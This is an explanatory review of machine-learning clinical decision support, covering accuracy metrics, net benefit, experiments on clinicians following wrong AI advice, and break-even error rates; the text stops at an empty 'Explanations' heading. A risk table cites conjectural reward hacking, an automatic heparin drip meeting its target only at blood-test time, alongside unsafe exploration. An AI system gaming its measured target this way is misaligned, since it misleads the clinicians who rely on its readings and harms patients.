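# Clinical safety of machine-learning decision support: over-reliance, biased training data and failures in use

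## What is machine-learning decision support, and how can it harm a patient?

A clinical decision support system is software that uses facts about a patient to give a clinician an assessment or recommendation. Computer versions date from the 1970s, when, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, they were time-consuming, connected poorly with other hospital systems and often stayed inside universities. Machine-learning decision support is the newer branch, in which software learns from data, usually the records or images of past patients, instead of following rules that experts wrote. The software produces a prediction, a flag or a recommendation, which the clinician may accept or reject.

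A wrong prediction harms a patient only when someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) point out in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that clinicians also make poor decisions without software. So the useful comparison is between patients whose clinicians have a decision-support tool and similar patients whose clinicians do not.

### Four kinds of tool

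The oldest kind of decision support follows fixed rules. For example, if a doctor orders a drug and the patient's record lists an allergy to it, the prescribing system shows a warning. Rule-based tools don't use machine learning, but they are the natural comparison, and some of the best experiments on how clinicians respond to computer advice used them. They usually reduce clinical error, though Challen and colleagues note that these tools have sometimes introduced new safety problems.

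A learned risk score gives a probability. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the model ADNEX as its running example. ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use this estimate to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients. The methods behind such scores range from ordinary regression to deep neural networks.

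Image-detection tools mark or classify what is in a scan or photograph. One system checks cross-sectional scans of the retina for disease that threatens sight.

The newest kind is the assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that answers in prose. A doctor might ask one which antibiotic suits a patient with failing kidneys. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes US clinicians' use of one such platform, OpenEvidence, whose monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less likely to notice a bad answer. The study did not measure what happened to patients. In the American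 Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of doctors said they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% to assist diagnosis.

The first kind follows rules that experts write and can cite evidence for, whereas the other three learn their behaviour from training data, as Challen (2019) explains in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*. If a regulator withdraws a drug, a hospital can rewrite a rule that day, but a learned tool needs new data that won't exist yet.

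### What the accuracy figures mean

Developers train a model by giving an algorithm many past cases, each with a label that records the outcome the model is to predict. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels closely. Labels can be unreliable. Experts disagree about which patients have pneumonia, and where nobody recorded the true outcome, developers train the model to predict a proxy label instead, which is a measurable stand-in such as a billing code.

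Suppose a hospital runs a finished model on 1,000 patients to flag sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 100 of them have it. The model flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. It does not flag 810 of the other 900, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
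|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A nurse who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the patient is really ill. This probability is the positive predictive value, which here is 80 out of 170, or 47%. More than half the alarms are false, even though sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. The positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to 7%.

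Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when illness is uncommon. The model is right about 890 of the first 1,000 patients, but software that never flagged anyone would be right about 900 and miss all 100 who are ill.

Most models produce a probability, and someone has to choose the decision threshold above which the screen shows a flag. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. With 100 ill patients and 900 others, there are 90,000 possible pairs of one ill patient and one other patient. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

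A model can rank patients well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised against the extensive operation. Checking the model's calibration would reveal this error, because about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk should turn out to be ill. In an external validation, a test on patients from a place or period that the developers had not used, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but 434 of the 894 women had cancer, 23% more than the model predicted.

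None of these figures takes account of what the errors cost. Net benefit does. It takes the true alarms per patient and subtracts the false alarms per patient, after multiplying the false alarms by a weight:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold. A threshold of 10% means that clinicians would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one ill patient, so each false alarm counts for a ninth as much as a true one. On the first ward the model scores (80 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 0.07, while flagging everybody and flagging nobody both score zero. On the ward where sepsis is rare it scores (8 − 11) ÷ 1,000, or −0.003. By this measure the second ward would do better to switch the model off, although the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue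 that good ranking and good calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can support decisions. Net benefit also has a limit, because it is calculated on the assumption that clinicians do what the flag suggests.

### From the record to the patient

The sepsis model uses the patient's pulse, temperature, blood results and typed notes. If a blood result is missing, a badly designed tool may still return a low risk, when giving no prediction would be safer. A tool can also fail when the equipment changes. Challen and colleagues cite a retinal-scan system that worked on images from one machine but not on those from another until its developers added a step to standardise them.

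The model then turns the data into a number. The number can be wrong because this patient differs from the training patients (distribution shift) or because the label was a poor stand-in for the illness. It can also be wrong because training treated all errors as equal. In a 2017 comparison of skin-lesion software with dermatologists, both had difficulty telling harmless moles from melanoma, but the doctors tended to call a doubtful lesion malignant. This tendency lowers a doctor's apparent accuracy but protects patients, and Challen and colleagues argue that software has to reproduce it.

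A red flag on the display looks the same whether the model's estimate is just over the threshold or close to certainty. Many learned models, especially neural networks, are called black boxes because they give no readable reason for their output. With LLM assistants, the concern is that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the output warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, considers this plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

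At this point a person has to judge the output. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that people are not always consistent reviewers. Over-reliance means giving a system's output more weight than its accuracy deserves. It includes automation bias, which is accepting the output in place of one's own search for evidence, and automation complacency, which is checking less closely because the system has usually been right or because attention is needed elsewhere. Two kinds of mistake follow. In a commission error the clinician acts on wrong output; in an omission error the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. (Readers will meet the same words in another sense: PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a patient-safety primer, uses them for errors of care in general, such as ordering an overdose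 or forgetting a drug that prevents clots.)

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports both mistakes in an experiment with rule-based alerts. In it, 120 medical students prescribed for nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. A faulty version gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one instead. With that version, the students missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios and left out the safe one in 64%. Overall, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and faulty alerts raised them by 86.6%, although the students could open a drug reference with one click and had been told to double-check. The students were not practising doctors, and the faulty version was wrong every time by design,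 so the figures show how much good or bad advice can affect prescribing, but not how often bad advice would cause errors on a ward.

Acting on a false alarm can harm a patient through unnecessary antibiotics, an unneeded scan or a week of worry. Challen gives the example of Apple Watch alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In early results from a large study, follow-up recordings confirmed only 34% of a small number of alerts. For LLM assistants, *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on infectious-disease advice, predicted commission errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

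In the last step, the patient's outcome goes back into the record. If a model predicts that a cancer patient will do badly, doctors may choose comfort care instead of trying to cure the disease. If the patient then dies, the death counts as a correct prediction and may enter the data for the next version of the model.

### Two early papers and their evidence

Researchers had described most of these routes to harm before hospitals had much experience with machine-learning tools. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini, 2017), a short opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, gave four warnings, some better supported than others.

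The first was that doctors would lose skill. They cited two experiments in which readers of mammograms and heart tracings did worse with misleading computer prompts. This is evidence of over-reliance in the moment, but it does not show that anyone's unaided ability declined over time, and loss of skill was still largely conjecture. Two years later, Challen found limited evidence of lost skill and thought it more apparent that people who train with decision support never learn to work without it.

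The second warning was about context missing from the record. A real model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The third was about hidden uncertainty. Doctors often disagree about what they see, but the labels used to train a model don't show that disagreement. In a study of tumour-cell counting, disagreement between observers undermined the software's performance. The fourth was about opacity. Researchers could trace the asthma error only in the one version of the pneumonia model whose rules they could read.

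Cabitza and colleagues asked that adoption depend on "proof of clinically important improvements in relevant outcomes" compared with usual care. Few makers have supplied such proof. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. Lunde searched one trial register and one index of publications, so may have missed some studies, but the shortfall is very large.

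In a 2019 paper for hospital safety staff, Challen and colleagues grouped the risks by when they expected each to matter. They adapted the long-term group from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues about autonomous systems in general.

| Horizon | Risk | What goes wrong | Evidence in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Distribution shift | Patients or equipment differ from the training data | Observed: a kidney-injury model gave more false alarms as the condition became rarer |
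| Short | Insensitivity to impact | Training ignores that some errors are worse than others | Observed in a test on skin images, not in care |
| Short | Black-box decisions | Nobody can inspect the reasoning, so faults surface late | Opacity was real; the harm was hypothetical |
| Short | Unsafe failure mode | The tool answers without enough information | Hypothetical |
| Medium | Automation complacency | Busy clinicians stop questioning a tool that is usually right | Observed with older automation |
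| Medium | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | Old data preserve a treatment that doctors should drop | Hypothetical |
| Medium | Self-fulfilling prediction | The prediction changes care and so brings itself about | Hypothetical |
| Long | Negative side effects | An automatic ventilator keeps oxygen up and damages the lungs | Conjecture |
| Long | Reward hacking | An automatic drip of heparin, a blood thinner, hits its target only at the moment of the blood test | Conjecture |
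| Long | Unsafe exploration | The drip tries dangerously large doses as it learns | Conjecture |
| Long | Unscalable oversight | An insulin pump needs a full account of every meal | Conjecture |

The paper describes the last four as "merely theoretical in medicine", though researchers had seen such behaviour in software test environments. All four concern machines that act and keep learning without a clinician's decision in between, so they fall largely outside decision support.

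The table is ordered by when the authors expected each kind of software to reach patients, which is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. It lists complacency as a medium-term risk, although experiments on over-reliance, including the one with prescribing alerts, had already been published. Unsafe failure is listed as a short-term risk on the basis of an imagined case. Neither paper discussed assistants that answer a doctor's question in prose.

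## How often do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

When a Swedish primary care doctor records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, software in the machine suggests a diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in ordinary care in one region for whom the software had reported one of these two irregular rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients then received blood thinners they did not need.

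Studies like this are scarce, because someone has to go back and work out the right answer for every patient. They also can't show what the doctor would have decided alone. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers choose cases whose answers they know, show clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice, and compare the results. Lyell and colleagues' experiment with prescribing alerts used this design.

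### Wrong readings and wrong treatment

Tsai and colleagues published an early experiment with ECGs in 2003. On tracings the computer had misread, residents (doctors in specialist training) were right 57% of the time without the computer's reading and 48% with it.

Wrong advice can also change the treatment clinicians recommend without changing their diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read the same ECG, each on a handout taken from a concealed stack. Some handouts also carried a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The wrong reading made no detectable difference to how residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore the heart's blood supply, compared with 10% of the others.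 Among residents who had diagnosed ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%, so perhaps the computer's agreement made them more willing to recommend the procedure. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but experiments that measure only diagnoses, as most do, probably miss some of the harm.

### Does experience protect?

The best-known experiment is from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion called BI-RADS. A suggested rating accompanied each image. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

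| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the publisher's summary, reports that radiologists did worse "at every level of expertise".

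Experience made a clearer difference in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, once with commercial detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

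Residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging rated these harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, up from 9. Among board-certified general radiologists, certainly normal ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and among specialist neuroradiologists they stayed at 19. The software also helped the residents most in finding aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%. Inexperience seems to increase both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

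Very experienced readers resisted the false marks on brain scans but were swayed by wrong BI-RADS ratings on mammograms, and the reason is unclear. Both groups were small, and the brain-scan group had only three neuroradiologists. Readers may have resisted the marks because they could check a marked spot by looking at it closely, whereas a BI-RADS rating is an overall judgement with no particular spot to check.

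Other studies have mostly found that expertise helps too. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often reduced accuracy, and experts and more self-confident participants were less likely to follow it. The largest difference by expertise was in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians judged from written records whether a child had autism. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. But only about ten decisions in the whole study involved wrong advice, so these percentages mean little by themselves.

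### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Detection software can also mislead by leaving a real cancer unmarked, since a reader who trusts it may then pass over the image. The first hints of this came from studies of older mammography software, in which the errors were the software's own rather than planted by researchers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without a detection program. The original researchers had found that the program had no significant effect on accuracy.

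Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses had cancelled out. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a reader who can't tell cancers from normal images and 1 for a perfect reader. They then estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would catch a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the program, and compared the estimates. With the program, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

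The program had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones, so it gave the best readers little help where they needed it. These readers also had more correct detections to lose, because unaided they found 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers. The result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory, the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and the main finding rests on six people. Those six were also classed as the best by their unaided scores, and people picked for a high score tend to do a little worse next time. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely.

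*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study, reports a similar result with modern AI software. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without the software and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it. The researchers had picked the cases so that the software missed a cancer in 14 and marked a healthy breast in another 14. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

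The eye movements only partly explain this. The readers' gaze settled on these cancers 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. That change is small compared with the loss of 32 points, so the readers may have seen many of the cancers and dismissed them.

The false marks had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. On the 14 healthy cases the software marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that readers may dismiss false marks and that software makers should focus on reducing missed cancers.

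Another possible explanation for both results is that the readers simply became less willing to recall women for further tests once they had the AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives some support to this. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, using software whose threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Two of the radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either had flagged it.

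| | Cancers found | Healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |
| Radiologists alone | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with software | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists' results moved closer to the software's on both measures. With the software, they missed 39 cancers they had caught unaided and caught 16 they had missed, but they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They mostly deferred to the software when they were already unsure. One reader withdrew 97 of 201 flags at the lowest level of suspicion and none at the highest. About a third of all the flags the readers withdrew were for women who had cancer.

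If this explanation is right, some of the apparent blindness to unmarked cancers came from readers becoming less likely to recall women in general. Missed cancers are no less harmful for that reason, but the drop from 71% to 39% shouldn't be used alone to measure harm, because false recalls also fell.

Software may also change how long clinicians spend reading images. In the aneurysm study, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues the time to double-read an exam fell from 21 to 13 seconds. In the eye-tracking study, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds and cases with none took 25. Shorter readings may reflect efficiency or complacency, and the timings don't show which. Some of the aneurysm readers said the software encouraged complacency, and many worried little about aneurysms it might miss because they assumed its makers had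 tuned it to miss very few. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that over-reliance is worse when clinicians have a heavy mental load, but none of these imaging studies varied the workload.

### Is the computer to blame?

LLM assistants write out a whole diagnosis instead of marking an image. Qazi and colleagues tested them in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

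Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice in half the cases averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score averages all six cases and the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

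In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial had no third group of doctors who saw the same errors in notes from a senior colleague, and such a group might have done just as badly.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a written diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy in both groups, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as often.

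Responses varied far more between individual doctors than between the labels on the advice. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected the advice both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% rejected the advice both times. Nothing the researchers measured about the doctors predicted who would be misled.

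Labelling advice as coming from AI may matter more when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that gave only correct advice, doctors were more accurate when they thought it came from AI. Doctors may therefore defer somewhat more to machines, but there is little sign that this explains the damage from wrong advice.

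Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be right about the cause, but the practical worry about software remains. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it, whereas software often gives its answer first. A faulty program can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

Another problem with calling these results over-reliance is that trusting the advice may have been reasonable. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had some reason to trust the eleventh. Planting errors in the advice shows how much harm wrong advice does, but to show that the trust was excessive, an experiment needs to give clinicians evidence that the tool is unreliable and test whether they act on that evidence.

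### Do clinicians notice that a tool is wrong?

In two online experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 doctors each decided whether to treat 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, and the doctors could learn this because they saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

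In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Doctors treated 89% of the patients with that label but only 56% of the others. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, a difference caused entirely by the false labels.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients the AI labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the rest. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0, they gave it 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. The rest of the error can't be attributed to them, because people often credit a useless treatment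 when most patients recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels.

The doctors may have learned so little partly because following the labels hid the evidence against the labels. A doctor who treats 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients sees only about three of them go untreated, too few to judge what the drug adds. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to the labels could be sensible for doctors who face an unknown disease and have no other information. In practice, doctors would know the disease and have the patient's history. The doctors' final judgement of the drug is harder to defend, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes.

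People may lose trust faster when they commit to their own answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students judged bone X-rays, then saw the output of a model that was correct on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, and could change their answers. Their stated trust in the AI fell during the study, even though each saw only three examinations. Wrong feedback still made them less accurate.

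### How far do the experiments carry over to real care?

The experiments show that wrong advice misleads many clinicians. They are much weaker evidence of how many it misleads on an ordinary working day.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Cases with wrong advice | Comparison with unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 | 2 of 8 | No |
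| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 10 of 20 | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 28 of 60 | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 | 3 of 6, in one group | No |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 | 9 of 21 | Yes |

The planted-error experiments used error rates of 25% to 50%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the 30% rate in the mammography experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A tool in clinical use should therefore mislead people less often overall, but each error could have a larger effect, because clinicians may grow wary of a tool that is wrong in every third case but stop checking one that has been right 99 times in a row. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because none of them ran long enough at a realistic error rate.

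Several experiments also lack an unaided group, so they can't separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Suppose radiologists get 80% of cases right with good suggestions and 20% with bad ones. The bad suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 points if they would have got 75% right alone, but by only 15 points if they would have got 35% right.

The participants in these experiments knew that a wrong answer would harm nobody. With a real patient, a doctor who will have to explain a missed cancer may check more carefully, but may also feel less free to overrule the software. Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Results from live screening are a useful check on these experiments. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, readers with AI support found more cancers than those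 without it.

Lastly, some of the systems studied are outdated. The mammography program that Povyakalo and colleagues studied dates from the 1990s, and newer models have replaced ChatGPT-4o. Better models make fewer errors, which matters a great deal for patients. But planted-error experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, and a better model doesn't obviously change that response, though its remaining mistakes may be even harder to spot.

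### How often can a tool be wrong and still help?

A tool that sometimes misleads people can still do more good than harm. Let U be the share of cases that clinicians get right unaided, R the share they get right when the advice is right, and W the share they get right when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong in a fraction e of cases, clinicians who use it will be right in (1 − e)R + eW of them. This is better than working alone only if

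e < (R − U) ÷ (R − W)

Suppose clinicians are right in 75% of cases without advice (U), 82% with right advice (R) and 46% with wrong advice (W). The break-even error rate, at which the tool adds as many errors as it prevents, is then 0.07 ÷ 0.36, or about 19%. If the tool were wrong in 10% of cases, right advice for 900 of 1,000 patients would prevent 63 errors and wrong advice for the other 100 would add 29, leaving 34 fewer errors overall.

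Those inputs are assumptions, and few experiments report all three. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment did, with U at 0.51, R at 0.92 and W at 0.22. These values give a break-even rate of 59%, so even a very unreliable alert would have helped the students on average.

General practitioners had less to gain from advice in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, where they diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. Correct advice raised the rate of correct diagnoses by 13.2 points in one set of cases and 16.5 in another, while wrong advice lowered it by 24 points. Because the sets contained different cases, the break-even rate, the share of wrong advice at which losses cancel gains, has to be calculated as the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This gives 35% or 41%. For choosing a management plan, the gains were 7.6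 and 18.5 points and the loss was 29, so the break-even rate could be as low as 21%. The doctors' confidence also rose by 5.7 points after they saw the wrong advice.

The simple formula uses the same U whether the tool is right or wrong. In practice, software tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, as the old mammography program did. An unaided clinician would often have been wrong there anyway, so a real error may reduce accuracy less than an error planted in an easy case.

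A more serious problem is that accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that the 63 errors prevented were unnecessary scans and the 29 added were missed cancers. Accuracy would rise while patients did worse. To allow for this, let k be the number of prevented errors that it would take to make up for one added error. The condition becomes

e < (R − U) ÷ [(R − U) + k(U − W)]

With the same assumed values, the break-even rate falls from 19% when k is 1 to about 5% when k is 5, and to just over 2% when k is 10. A hospital must therefore decide which mistakes it most wants to avoid before it can judge whether a tool is accurate enough.

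An average can also hide rare but very large errors. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* sorts readings by how far the AI's probability was from the truth, on a scale of 0 to 100. Where the AI was off by less than 20 points, its help improved the radiologists' performance by an average of 0.7 points, over 176,130 readings. Where it was off by more than 80, meaning it was confident and wrong, they did 16.8 points worse. There were only 371 such readings, so their combined loss was about a twentieth of the combined gain from the accurate ones.

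## What reduces over-reliance without making clinicians ignore good advice?

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice. The usual example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, working from a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

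The trial did not measure whether the doctors saw good answers and dismissed them. They may have asked poor questions, since nobody had trained them in prompting, or stuck to the first diagnosis they thought of. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that all these explanations remain untested. The scoring may also have favoured the model. It gave marks for listing the findings for and against each of three diagnoses, so software that writes long answers in seconds could gain marks through thoroughness.

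Other trials have been more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused Goh and colleagues' six cases with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first.

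GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain this gain. In the later trial, a facilitator showed the clinicians how to paste the whole case into the system, so they didn't need to devise a prompt. The system also set out where its diagnoses agreed with the clinician's and where they differed, and criticised each one. Difficulty using the chatbot may therefore have held back doctors in the earlier trial more than unwillingness to believe it. The later trial can't confirm this, because none of its groups used ordinary GPT-4 and its participants had more experience with such tools.

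### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Clinicians rely on a tool appropriately when they follow its right advice and reject its wrong advice. Researchers need to measure these separately, because a single accuracy score can hide a decline in one of them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only cases where a person's first answer differs from the tool's. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions the person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of right suggestions the person does not switch to.

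In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who gave a wrong first answer and then saw right advice switched to the right answer only 139 out of 1,384 times (10%). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they abandoned their answer 82 out of 569 times (14%). They avoided most of the wrong advice, but only because they rarely changed their minds.

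Radiologists also rarely changed their diagnoses to match a model's in an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*. Eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans, first alone and then with the model's prediction. On average, each disagreed with the model on about 23 scans and changed the diagnosis on fewer than five of them. On the roughly 18 scans where they overruled the model, they were right about 8 times and the model about 10 times. Under-reliance therefore lowered their accuracy only slightly. They were right on 63% of scans alone and 66% with the model, and would have been right on 69% if they had always accepted its answer.

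*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and Salz, 2023) offers an explanation for this kind of result. In its experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although a person and a model can easily make the same mistake about the same shadow on an image.

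A remedy for over-reliance helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong if it widens the gap between how often they follow each. Merely lowering their trust in the tool doesn't do this. Suppose clinicians follow 90% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, and a warning message reduces both figures by 15 points. If the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, clinicians will follow 15 fewer wrong suggestions and 135 fewer right ones. That is a poor trade, even though some of the 135 rejections will do no harm because the clinician would have reached the same answer alone.

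The same warning would look much better in an experiment where half the suggestions are wrong, because it would stop clinicians from following 75 wrong suggestions and 75 right ones. Experiments with many planted errors therefore tend to overstate the benefit of any remedy that makes people more suspicious.

### Explanations

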